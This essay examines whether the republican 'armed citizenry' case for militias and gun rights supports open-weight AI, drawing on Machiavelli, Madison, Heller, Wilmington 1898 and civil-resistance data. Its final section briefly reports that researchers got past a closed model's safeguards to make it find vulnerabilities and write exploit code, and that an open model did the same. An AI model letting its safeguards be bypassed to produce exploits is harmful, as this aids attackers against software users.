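# The armed citizenry argument for open-weight AI

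## The doctrine: from Machiavelli's militia to the Second Amendment

The armed citizenry argument for open-weight AI extends to AI models the republican claim that rulers behave better when ordinary citizens hold the means of force. Its defenders argue that if ordinary people hold powerful models of their own, no government or company can monopolise that power. A model's weights are the numbers that encode what it has learned, and whoever holds them and has enough hardware can run the model. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access only through a service, which the provider, or a government acting through the provider, can cut off. The claim about weapons is some five centuries old, and the people who made it disagreed about who should be armed, who should command them and why arming them would help.

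### Machiavelli and a state's own arms

Niccolò Machiavelli served the Florentine republic as a secretary from 1498 to 1512, when Italian states fought most of their wars with hired captains. In chapter 12 of *The Prince*, he argues that a small wage will persuade a man to enlist in peacetime but not to die for his employer. An able captain will pursue his own power, perhaps at his employer's expense, and a poor one will lose the war. In chapter 13, Machiavelli argues that auxiliaries, troops borrowed from another ruler, are even worse because they arrive united and obey someone else. The borrower is ruined if they lose and becomes their prisoner if they win. He concludes that a prince should rely on "his own arms", meaning subjects, citizens or dependants.

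None of this restrains the prince. Chapter 20 even advises a new ruler to arm his subjects because their arms then become his. Machiavelli introduces the idea of restraint in the *Discourses*, his commentary on the Roman republic. Rome, unlike Venice, fought with its common people, so its senate could not ignore them. When the plebeians wanted a law, they sometimes refused to enlist, and the senate had to give them part of what they asked. They gained leverage by withholding service the state needed rather than by turning weapons on the senate.

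In the *Art of War* (1521) Machiavelli added that nobody should make a living as a soldier, since men who live by war have an interest in war continuing. The dialogue's main speaker also answers the worry that armed citizens will revolt. He says that law and good order make their arms safe, and that Rome stayed free and armed for four hundred years and Sparta for eight hundred.

Machiavelli had by then tried the idea. At his urging, Florence conscripted a militia, and a law of 1506 put nine magistrates in charge of it. The city armed and drilled the recruits, who came from the countryside it ruled and had no say in its government. The militia was therefore entirely an instrument of the state. Spanish troops routed it at Prato in 1512.

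### Land, pamphlets and Blackstone

James Harrington gave the doctrine an economic basis in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), which he published under Cromwell's military rule. Harrington reasoned that an army must eat, so whoever owns the land that feeds it will end up commanding it. He argued that a country becomes an absolute monarchy when one man owns most of the land and a commonwealth when many own it. He therefore proposed a citizen militia and a cap on landed estates. He excluded servants from the militia because they depended on a master for their living and would fight for him.

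The dispute over standing armies intensified in 1697, when William III wanted to keep his wartime army after making peace with France. John Trenchard and Walter Moyle published a pamphlet arguing that a standing army is inconsistent with free government. Andrew Fletcher, a Scottish politician, proposed compulsory camps where every young man would train for a year or two. Daniel Defoe disagreed with them, arguing that an army is no danger to liberty if Parliament must vote to pay it, since Parliament can cut off its funding. His alternative restrains rulers through control of money and doesn't require armed citizens.

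William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–69), which generations of American lawyers studied, lists having arms as the last of five "auxiliary" rights that protect life, liberty and property, after Parliament, limits on the king's prerogative, the courts and the right of petition. Blackstone considered it a legal allowance, "under due restrictions", of a natural right of resistance and self-preservation when the law fails to restrain oppression. The right now belonged to individual subjects and did not depend on serving in a militia under officers. Much of the later confusion arose because American arguments combined Blackstone's private right with Machiavelli's conscript militia.

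### Madison's arithmetic

The American founders inherited the suspicion of standing armies but still authorised one. Lund and Winkler explain in *The Second Amendment* that the Revolutionary War had shown that the country could not rely on militia forces for national defence, and that the Constitutional Convention gave the federal government almost unfettered authority to keep armies in peacetime and to regulate the militia. Anti-Federalists, the Constitution's opponents, objected that the states would lose their main defence against federal usurpation. Both sides assumed that the federal government should have no authority to disarm the citizenry, but they disagreed over whether an armed populace could deter that government.

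James Madison came closest to putting the doctrine into numbers, in *Federalist* 46 (1788). He thought it extravagant to suppose that the people and the states would watch for years while a hostile army grew, but he granted it for the sake of argument. He wrote that no country could sustain a standing army larger than a hundredth of its population, or a twenty-fifth of those able to bear arms. For the United States that meant at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, who would face a militia of "near half a million of citizens with arms in their hands".

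The figures hang together. An army of 25,000 to 30,000 at one per cent implies a population of 2.5 to 3 million, and at one in twenty-five it implies 625,000 to 750,000 men able to fight, of whom Madison's militia would take in roughly two thirds to four fifths. The odds come out between 17 and 20 to one:

$$\frac{500{,}000}{30{,}000} \approx 17, \qquad \frac{500{,}000}{25{,}000} = 20$$

Madison's population estimate was too low. The first census, in 1790, counted about 3.9 million people, nearly 700,000 of them enslaved. Applying his one per cent to everyone gives an army of 39,000. The correction would probably not have changed his argument, since the militia would still outnumber that army by about 13 to one.

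The sum leaves out the quality of the weapons. Comparing the number of men on each side works only if a militiaman's gun is roughly a match for a soldier's. In 1788 it was, and Lund and Winkler note that civilians kept at home the same weapons they would carry on militia duty. They add that modern soldiers carry arms quite different from those thought suitable for civilians, and that virtually no one now believes an armed populace could beat the American military in battle.

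Madison's case relied on local institutions as well as guns. His half million militiamen have officers chosen from among themselves and are united and led by state governments they trust. In Europe, he wrote, kings were afraid to let their people have arms. He thought arms alone might be enough for Europeans to throw off their rulers, writing that it was "not certain" they would fail. But if they also had local governments of their own choosing and militia officers loyal to those governments, he was sure that every tyranny in Europe would fall.

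### Three mechanisms under one name

By 1791, when the states ratified the Second Amendment, writers in this tradition were relying on at least three different accounts of how arms protect liberty, often in the same paragraph.

One way an armed citizenry can restrain a ruler is replacement: part-time citizens do the fighting, so the ruler has no standing army to misuse. This is the central argument of Machiavelli and the 1697 pamphlets, and it works only while the militia is the country's main force. If the state keeps a large professional army anyway, replacement has failed, no matter how many rifles citizens own.

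Madison's subject is deterrence, which starts from that failure, when the army already exists. Armed citizens could defeat the army, or at least inflict more losses than using it would be worth. Deterrence depends on the relative strength of the two sides, whether citizens can act together, and whether a ruler believes they would. It doesn't require the people who hold the arms to be virtuous, which is part of its appeal and part of what worries its critics.

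The remaining account concerns what bearing arms does to the citizen. Republican writers thought of unfreedom as domination, or subjection to another's unchecked power, whether or not that power is used. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived the idea in *Republicanism* (1997), illustrates it with a slave whose kind master never interferes but could at any time. A disarmed people with a well-behaved army is in a similar position. The historian J. G. A. Pocock traced in *The Machiavellian Moment* (1975) how republican writers expected service in arms to make people independent and willing to put the common good first. On this account, training and serving alongside others matter as much as the weapon, and owning a gun does not by itself develop these qualities.

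Advocates who draw on the prestige of all three have to specify which one their argument depends on. Evidence that armed populations seldom defeat armies would weaken the argument from deterrence but barely affect the one from formation. The objection that a provider could cut off access tomorrow is a complaint about domination, and it would stand even if no tyrant ever appeared.

### The modern dispute

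For most of the twentieth century, American law professors paid little attention to the Second Amendment. In *The Embarrassing Second Amendment* (1989), Sanford Levinson, a liberal constitutional scholar at the University of Texas, argued that they were avoiding a text whose republican history they would have taken seriously in any other clause. He also answered the objection that armed civilians could not defeat a modern army. A state must weigh likely losses among its own soldiers and officials before suppressing an armed population, which it need not do with a wholly disarmed one. This argument requires armed citizens only to deter the state, not to defeat it. It is much more plausible today than Madison's version, though it does not ensure that the people who take up arms are in the right. Levinson's essay made the individual-right reading more respectable. On that reading, the amendment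 protects each person's right to arms regardless of militia service.

David Williams accepted the republican history but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Civic Republicanism and the Citizen Militia* (1991), he argued that republicans meant to entrust arms to the whole people, organised in a universal militia that trained its members to act for the common good, rather than to anyone who wanted them. Today's gun owners are a self-selected part of the population with no common discipline, the kind of armed faction that republicans feared. The National Guard cannot replace the universal militia because it is small and under substantial federal control. Williams held that the republican argument depended on a universal militia, which no longer exists.

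One can reply that the condition never held, since Congress's Militia Act of 1792 enrolled only free white men between 18 and 45, a self-interested part of the people. But this reply weakens the other side's case at least as much, because it means the founding generation offers no working example of the universal militia that was supposed to restrain rulers.

The historian Saul Cornell, in *A Well-Regulated Militia* (2006), rejected both the view that the Second Amendment protects a private right and the view that it protects only the states. He argued that the founders saw bearing arms as a civic duty: a man bought a musket at his own expense, turned up to muster and obeyed his officers. Much of the historical record fits this account. In a separate essay accompanying his joint text with Lund, Winkler describes compulsory musters with gun inspections, registries of militia weapons, occasional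 door-to-door surveys and broad bans on possession by people the founders distrusted, including slaves and loyalists. He denies that the amendment protected any right to revolt. An AI policy based on this militia would register the people who hold the weights and inspect what they run, which is very different from letting anyone download a model freely.

In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the individual right and struck down Washington's near-total ban on handguns. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion gives three reasons why the founders thought a militia necessary to a free state. It repels invasions and puts down insurrections, it makes large standing armies unnecessary, and able-bodied men trained in arms and organised "are better able to resist tyranny". These reasons include two of the older mechanisms, replacement and deterrence.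 Scalia conceded that perhaps "no amount of small arms could be useful against modern-day bombers and tanks", but held that this poor fit between the militia's purpose and the modern right could not change the right's meaning. He treated self-defence as the right's core lawful purpose. American law therefore protects gun ownership whether or not it restrains the government.

Some lawyers want to revive the theory. Petitt, in *Tyranny Prevention*, argues that preventing tyranny is part of the amendment's core and that some military-style weapons must be protected for it to mean anything. Petitt follows Madison's *Federalist* 47 in defining tyranny as the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands. Prevention then includes anything that stops such accumulation in advance, without a shot fired. This is broader than armed resistance and closer to what advocates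 of open weights have in mind.

*Heller* also left unclear how to treat new weapons. Scalia read precedent to protect arms in common lawful use. White calls this test circular in *From Muskets to Machine Guns?* because a weapon earns protection by becoming popular, which an early enough ban can prevent. The Supreme Court is now considering a very popular weapon in *Viramontes v. Cook County, IL* (2026), where the question is whether the Constitution guarantees a right to possess AR-15-type semiautomatic rifles. The justices heard argument on 2 December 2026, and press accounts differed. CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026) described a close division, while ABC News' *Supreme Court appears likely to strike bans on AR-15 assault-style guns* (2026) described a probable win for gun owners.

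### Files, code and weights

Model weights are files, and the closest existing litigation also concerns files. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes designs that let anyone with a 3D printer make gun parts and a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop, and the legislature then made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who lacks a manufacturer's licence.

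The company sued mainly under the First Amendment, because the state had restricted the act of publishing. Blackman (2020), one of the company's lawyers, writes in *The Right to Code and Share Arms* that it had only ever challenged limits on spreading the information, not on how people use the files. The plaintiffs also brought a Second Amendment claim, but the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held in February 2026 that they lacked standing, because they had not alleged that the law stopped any of them from printing a gun. The opinion is an appendix to Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026).

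On speech, the judges had three older rulings to work with:

- In *Bernstein* (1999), a decision the Ninth Circuit later withdrew, the majority treated encryption source code as expression because people can read it and cryptographers used it to exchange ideas. It left open the status of object code, the machine-readable form.
- In *Junger* (2000) the Sixth Circuit went further and protected source code generally, leaving its practical function to be weighed when a court asks whether the regulation is justified.
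- In *Corley* (2001) the Second Circuit covered object code as well when one programmer passes it to another. It still upheld the ban on distributing a DVD-decryption program, because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

The Third Circuit agreed that code can be speech but held that First Amendment coverage "cannot be assumed". A publisher must show that the code has an expressive use, and courts should consider its technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys. The court affirmed the dismissal because Defense Distributed had not pleaded enough to meet this test. Two weeks later, a federal district court in Florida adopted the same five factors, as Defense Distributed notes in its petition asking the Supreme Court to follow *Junger* instead. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November 2026. At the start of December,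 the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) showed no decision on whether to hear the case.

None of these rulings concerned model weights, so applying them to weights requires inference. Weights look more like object code than source code, because people ordinarily use them to make a computer do something rather than read them for their ideas. That makes them harder to defend as speech under the Third Circuit's test. A developer who releases weights alongside a paper, so that researchers can study and alter the model, has a better claim than one who posts a finished tool, and *Corley*'s treatment of exchanges between programmers would support that claim. Even then, a government could argue that it was regulating what the model can do, the ground on which the *Corley* court upheld the DVD law.

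A plaintiff making a Second Amendment claim would first have to persuade a court that model weights, which are a file of numbers, are a bearable arm. A free-speech argument is more promising, but it protects only a publisher who wants to release the weights and gives citizens no claim on those of a closed model. A judge applying it would also have no reason to ask whether wide possession of the model restrains anyone in power.

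## What history and statistics show about armed citizens and rulers

The armed citizenry argument depends on whether widely held arms restrain rulers, a question courts can avoid. The oldest evidence comes from militias' performance in war, which matters because a militia can replace a standing army only if it can fight.

### Two militias at war

Machiavelli's militia had one real success, when it helped Florence retake Pisa in 1509. Three years later Pope Julius II's alliance, the Holy League, sent a Spanish army against Florence to restore the exiled Medici family. Piero Soderini, the head of the republic, kept most of his troops in Florence, left a garrison at nearby Prato and refused to pay the Spanish commander to withdraw. In a letter quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *The Machiavellian Massacre*, Machiavelli wrote that Prato's defenders all fled "after slight resistance" and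 that more than 4,000 people died in the sack. The terrified Florentines ousted Soderini, and the Medici returned.

Soderini's decisions partly explain this. But Colish (1998) notes in *Machiavelli's Art of War* that specialists in Renaissance warfare have amply confirmed an older complaint that Machiavelli's praise of citizen militias ignored how armies of his day fought and won. Prato is therefore evidence against replacing professional soldiers with citizen militias, since a republic that relied on part-time soldiers fell to professionals. It is weak evidence on whether armed subjects can deter their own ruler, because these conscripts served the state and had no say in it. The Medici later rebuilt the militia for their own use.

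The American militia has a more mixed record. Ten days after Connecticut militiamen ran from a British landing on Manhattan, George Washington told the president of Congress in *Letter from George Washington to John Hancock (September 25, 1776)* that to depend on militia was "resting upon a broken staff". He wrote that men fresh from home fell sick, deserted and spread indiscipline to the regulars. Towns were paying $20 or $30 for a few months' militia service, so few men would enlist for longer. He thought keeping 50,000 or 100,000 men in constant pay would be cheaper than filling half the ranks with militia, and said that under oath he would call the militia more harmful than useful on the whole. He considered the evils of a standing army "remote" but thought ruin was certain without one. Hitchcock, another officer at Harlem, told John Adams in *From Daniel Hitchcock, 9 September 1776*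 that the militia were "not worth a farthing" and were going home by the hundred.

Both men were asking for money to recruit a permanent army after a run of defeats. Militia did better elsewhere. Thousands of militiamen helped trap a British army at Saratoga in 1777. At Cowpens in 1781, Daniel Morgan asked his militia to fire only two or three volleys before falling back behind his regulars, and he won. The historian John Shy argued in *A People Numerous and Armed* (1976) that the militia mattered most away from the battlefield. Wherever the British army was absent, local militia controlled the countryside, intimidated loyalists and made undecided neighbours choose a side.

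If Shy is right, Americans used the same muskets to resist a distant king and to coerce their neighbors. Madison cited the Revolutionary War as proof that half a million militiamen could beat a federal army, but the Americans won it with regulars, French troops and a French fleet. The war better supports Levinson's modest claim that an armed population makes repression harder.

### Wilmington, 1898

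In 1898 Wilmington was North Carolina's largest city, and most of its residents were Black. An alliance of Republicans and Populists, the farmers' party, had won control of the state. Raymer explains in *The Wilmington Coup* that the allies disagreed about the gold standard but agreed on education and voting rights. Black men served as aldermen and policemen in Wilmington.

The Democrats campaigned that autumn to restore white rule. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Political Violence and Racial Inequality in America*, a secret club called the White Government Union registered white voters, while its paramilitary arm, the Red Shirts, held armed marches. Alfred Waddell, a former congressman, urged white audiences to choke the Cape Fear River with Black bodies if necessary to win. He told a crowd on the eve of the vote, "You are armed and prepared," in a speech that PBS's *American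 Coup* dramatises.

The Democrats won the state legislature on 8 November, but Wilmington's mayor and aldermen were not up for election. The next day white citizens met and declared that they would never again "be ruled by men of African origin". On 10 November Waddell led an armed crowd from the armoury of the Wilmington Light Infantry to the office of the *Daily Record*, a Black-owned newspaper, and the crowd burned it. White gunmen then shot Black residents in the streets. The Light Infantry, a unit of the state militia, joined them. That afternoon the leaders forced the mayor, the aldermen and the police chief to resign and made Waddell mayor.

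Nobody knows how many people died. Blanchard (2012), in *1898 — Nov 10, White Racial Riot & Political Violence (local coup d'état)*, puts the toll at 22 to 26, based on a state commission's report, and lists other estimates as high as 300. According to History News Network's *Report calls 1898 N.C. riot an insurrection*, the commission concluded that white supremacists had planned the violence for months as part of a statewide effort. After the violence, state officials passed laws that kept most Black citizens from voting until the civil rights movement. Neither the governor nor the president restored the elected city government.

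Wilmington is the kind of case David Williams warned about, in which a self-selected armed faction seizes power. The attackers described themselves as free men throwing off a tyranny, but they used their weapons to impose a power their neighbours could not check. An advocate of wide gun ownership can answer, with some justification, that the fault lay in unequal arms, since white merchants had refused to sell guns to Black residents. In the 1960s, armed Black volunteers called the Deacons for Defense protected civil rights workers in Louisiana when the police would not. But even with equal access to guns, Black residents of Wilmington would not have had the Light Infantry on their side, or a governor willing to use it to protect them.

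In New Orleans in 1874, several thousand members of the White League, another white supremacist paramilitary, defeated the police and state militia and drove out Louisiana's Republican government. They gave up power within days, when federal troops arrived, so in this case the standing army protected the elected government from armed citizens.

Advocates have a better example in Athens, Tennessee. On election day in August 1946, deputies working for the county's political machine took ballot boxes to the jail. Veterans of the Second World War took rifles from the National Guard armoury, besieged the jail and recovered the boxes. When the votes were counted, the veterans' candidates had won. Deterrence in Madison's sense requires citizens who can organise against officials who are cheating them, as these veterans could. But the veterans were fighting a few dozen deputies, they used government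 rifles, and neither the state nor the federal government sent soldiers against them.

### Cheap weapons and needed soldiers

Individual cases support either side, so some writers have looked for a general rule. George Orwell proposed one in his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*. He wrote that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. People who cite the rule often omit his condition that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

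Orwell admitted exceptions, and more have appeared since. The Kalashnikov rifle is cheap, simple and easy to smuggle, and many of the countries where it is widespread have been dictatorships or have collapsed into civil war. Orwell foresaw some of this. He thought an atomic bomb as easy to make as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, but might also have plunged the world back into barbarism.

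Research on mass armies offers a different explanation for why the vote spread during the age of the rifle. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) used data on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century, because they could move and feed huge forces, and that precision weapons made such armies less attractive in the late twentieth. They found little sign that the French Revolution was a turning point in mobilisation, which counts against the view that republican citizenship created the mass army.

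That study explains the size of armies but doesn't address what soldiers got in return. In a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that once states needed conscripts instead of mercenaries, elites had to make the population willing to fight, so they provided public goods, took less for themselves and tried to make their subjects more alike through nation-building. Scheve and Stasavage found in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) that countries which mobilised heavily for the First World War raised their top income tax rates far more than countries that did not. Swedish campaigners linked military service to voting rights with the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote". Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901 and adopted votes for all men in 1909.

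The state owned the rifle in that slogan. Swedish conscripts had leverage because their government needed them to serve, much as the Roman plebeians had leverage when they refused to enlist. Private gun ownership plays no part in this account. The bargain also does not always produce liberty, as the conscript armies of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union show.

### Comparing countries by their guns

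*Is there a Relationship between Guns and Freedom?* (Kopel, Moody and Nemerov, 2008) is the statistical study that advocates cite most often. It covers the 59 nations with data on guns per person and compares gun ownership with five scores: Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberty, Transparency International's corruption index, the World Bank's figures for purchasing power and the Heritage Foundation's index of economic freedom. Higher gun ownership had a statistically significant association with lower corruption and better economic scores.

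Kopel called the relationships "complex" in a Volokh Conspiracy post of the same title, which gives the working paper's abstract. In that version, the countries with the most guns scored better than the rest, but countries in the middle did no better than those with the fewest. If each extra gun made a government a little more careful, the middle group should have scored better than the lowest. A sympathetic commentary from the Cato Institute conceded that no simple conclusion is possible, because guns are easy to get in Switzerland and Israel but also in Lebanon and Ivory Coast.

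Even a smooth correlation would leave the cause open. Suppose a country's freedom \(F\) depends on its gun density \(G\) and its wealth \(W\):

$$F = a + \beta G + \gamma W + \varepsilon$$

Here \(\beta\) is the true effect of guns, \(\gamma\) the effect of wealth and \(\varepsilon\) everything else, which for simplicity has no connection with guns or wealth. A researcher who compares freedom with guns alone will estimate, in a large sample,

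$$\beta + \gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G,W)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

If richer people buy more guns and richer countries tend to be freer, the second term is positive. The comparison then shows a link between guns and freedom even when \(\beta\) is zero. Adding wealth to the calculation fixes only that problem. Freedom may also lead to gun ownership, because a government that trusts its citizens has less reason to disarm them. A convincing test would follow countries over time and use changes in gun ownership that had nothing to do with politics. A comparison of 59 countries at one moment cannot do that, so the study neither establishes nor refutes the doctrine.

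### Comparing campaigns by their methods

Erica Chenoweth began research in 2006 believing that only violent force achieved major political change, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019). To test that belief, Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought large goals such as removing a regime or ending an occupation, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008). They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its demands within two years of ending and had a discernible part in the result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Among campaigns that met with repression, they put the nonviolent advantage at six to one.

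Stephan and Chenoweth's explanation is that more people will join a strike or a boycott than a guerrilla band, and that a broad unarmed movement is more likely to win over soldiers and officials. An armed movement, they argue, gives the regime a justification for shooting back.

Critics object that people choose their methods for reasons that also affect their chances of success. Rebels may take up arms where peaceful protest is hopeless, so violent campaigns would fail more often even if violence were the better tactic in those places. The data may also omit small peaceful movements that a police state crushed within a week. The two researchers replied that the difference remained after they controlled for regime type and repression, and that they had asked experts to help find missing cases. This answers only part of the objection, because regimes differ in ways that no index records and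 experts are unlikely to recall protests that went unnoticed.

Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley pointed out in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018) that many movements classed as nonviolent included riots and petrol bombs. Their finding weakens the case for strict nonviolence but does little to support the case for guns, because the violence they studied did not involve firearms.

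Both violent and nonviolent revolutions have since become less likely to succeed. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, and only 8 per cent of violent ones. Chenoweth's explanations include smaller crowds, too much reliance on street demonstrations and governments that have learned to divide and outlast their opponents. Nonviolent revolutions went from being about twice as likely to succeed as violent ones to about four times as likely.

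None of these figures properly measures deterrence. If a ruler abandons a crackdown because too many households own rifles, no campaign begins, so the data set has no entry for it. Stephan and Chenoweth show that armed revolt is usually a poor way to remove a ruler, but this doesn't establish whether the possibility of revolt restrains rulers.

### Which mechanism holds up

The evidence best supports the idea that rulers make concessions when they need the cooperation of many people who can refuse it. Machiavelli found this idea in Rome, and later writers merged it with replacement. The research on mass armies and the data on civil resistance both support it, though neither can prove it. Strict replacement did badly at Prato and needed a great deal of help from professional soldiers in America.

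Privately owned weapons could still deter a ruler. This is most plausible against a weak local government, as in Athens, Tennessee, or an occupier far from home, and least plausible against an army with the bombers and tanks that the *Heller* majority acknowledged. The Wilmington Light Infantry is evidence against the hope that service in arms makes people put the common good first. The unit had drilled together for decades when it took part in the 1898 coup against the city's elected government.

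Refusal gives people leverage over a ruler only as long as the ruler needs them, and Onorato and his colleagues found that precision weapons had already reduced the need for soldiers.

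## The case for open weights, and how much power they give

Most defenders of open weights talk about innovation and prices. A smaller group focuses on power, and some of them openly borrow from the gun debate.

### Who makes the argument

George Hotz, a programmer who became known for hacking the iPhone, gave the bluntest version of the argument in a 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for George Hotz*). Fridman suggested that language models would make violence easier for people who now lack the skill for it. Hotz answered that this reasoning leads to "intelligence control", under which only good people may have intelligence, and he found that idea horrifying. He said he "kind of" accepted that the best defence against a bad guy with a gun is a good guy with a gun, and really accepted the equivalent claim about intelligence. He said he could respect someone who thought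 nobody should have powerful AI, but not someone who would give it only to "trusted authorities".

Hotz argues that if good people outnumber bad ones, giving AI to everyone arms more good people than bad, whereas giving it to a few risks those few being bad. This argument works only if one defender can roughly cancel out one attacker. Hotz also said that companies can keep their weights closed because the weights are their product. He objected to secrecy justified by safety, so his argument opposes a ban on release but does not oblige anyone to release their weights.

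Jeremy Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than they could for a computer or a pen. A regulator who demands a guarantee therefore pushes developers to keep the full model to themselves and offer the public a narrow service. Howard thinks that if AI becomes enormously powerful, the resulting gap in power between people inside the company and everyone else will be unsustainable. His objection is about domination, because a company whose secret model handled most of what people read and wrote could shape their beliefs and censor what it liked.

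In *The Right to Bear Technology*, Katherine Boyle (2025), an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues more broadly that Americans' sense that they have a right to use technology freely comes from the Second Amendment, which she points out is the only amendment that names a technology. She never mentions model weights. Her history of Silicon Valley is largely about missiles and radar jammers built for the Pentagon, so most of the technology she celebrates armed the government.

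*AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment* (2026), a post by the gun-rights group Open Source Defense, comes closer. It argues that the First Amendment is the usual legal defence for technology, but the Second suits dangerous technology better because it accepts the danger and spreads the technology widely anyway. Yet the model the group wanted to protect from the government, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was closed. A reader pointed out in a comment below the post that models people can run locally are harder to pressure than companies with huge losses and capital needs.

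Scott Alexander agrees that open weights give people power, but he doesn't campaign for them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he writes that open weights are the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, and that they could determine whether people become "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". He doubts that open weights will last, because he expects criminals to use them to cause a serious but limited disaster, after which a panicked government will ban them. Since waiting does little harm and the possible benefit is large, he would let the advocates try.

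The most prominent statement on open weights, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), hardly uses the armed citizenry argument. The letter's first signatories, on 24 July, were twenty-five companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Palantir. They argue that open weights widen access, lower prices, free customers from dependence on one provider and help defenders find security flaws. They warn against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers", but the harms they name are weak competition and single points of failure, not tyranny. The letter is therefore evidence that open weights have wide support, but not that the armed citizenry argument does.

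### Five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument. Put together, it needs five premises:

1. Concentrated control of powerful AI invites domination.
2. Nobody can recall weights that people already hold.
3. Those weights give their holders enough capability to matter.
4. Holders can turn that capability against a state or company that abuses its power.
5. The benefit exceeds the harm from misuse.

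The next section covers the fifth, which depends on what attackers do with the same models. Events in June 2026 tested the first two.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for a small group of cyber-defence partners. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government lifted the controls on 30 June,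 and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

A single order removed a model from users worldwide within days of its release, which counts in favour of the first premise even if the order was not tyrannical. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described a continuing risk that the government could turn the company's models off whenever it saw fit. The model came back with an added filter that blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and Anthropic promised government testers expanded early access to future models.

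Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same exploit demonstration. Anyone who had downloaded it kept it throughout June. The order clearly illustrates the second premise, because it interrupted lawful users' work with Fable 5 but left the disputed capability in circulation.

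Existing US law also makes it harder to recall a released model. The policy analyst Kristian Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, notes that placing a developer on the US Entity List restricts exports to that developer but doesn't stop an American from downloading its public model. A ban on the model file under emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for informational materials. Congress could change either rule, and a government can punish people for possessing copies it cannot retrieve, but it would have to find those copies one at a time.

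### How far behind, and on whose hardware

A permanent copy of a weak model would be worth little, so the third premise depends first on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by counting back from each open-weight model to the day a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best from an American developer, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

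The lag is longer for hacking. Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI, puts the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Jack Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute found a larger gap when a model had to chain many steps into a complete attack.

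A lag in months can be turned into a difference in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an evaluation group that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can finish half the time. For closed models that length doubles every 5.5 months, and open models trail by about 4.4 months. The closed model can therefore handle tasks longer by a factor of

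$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

The lag hardly matters for reading a city's contracts, but it might matter a great deal in a contest against someone using the better model. These figures also compare only public models, and Raschka cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Alexander finds the lag reassuring because defenders would have about six months to use closed models to prepare for a dangerous open one. Advocates of the armed citizenry argument cannot take the same comfort, because defences that protect society from rogue users of open models also protect a government from its citizens.

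Hardware is the larger obstacle. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, most of them stored in a four-bit format. With the format's scaling factors, that comes to 4.25 bits each, or about 1.49 terabytes. Some parts of the model take more bits, which brings the total to roughly 1.55 terabytes. The largest consumer graphics cards hold 32 gigabytes and a current data-centre chip holds 288:

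$$\frac{1{,}550}{32} \approx 48.4, \qquad \frac{1{,}550}{288} \approx 5.4$$

Holding the model therefore takes 49 consumer cards or 6 data-centre chips, not counting working memory. K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, or fragment of text, but it selects a different set each time, so the rest must stay quickly accessible. At the $1,999 launch price of Nvidia's 32-gigabyte card, 49 cards would cost about $98,000. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving K3, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. A university or a newspaper group could afford a machine that runs the model slowly. A household would need a model about a fiftieth of the size, which may still be good enough for many uses.

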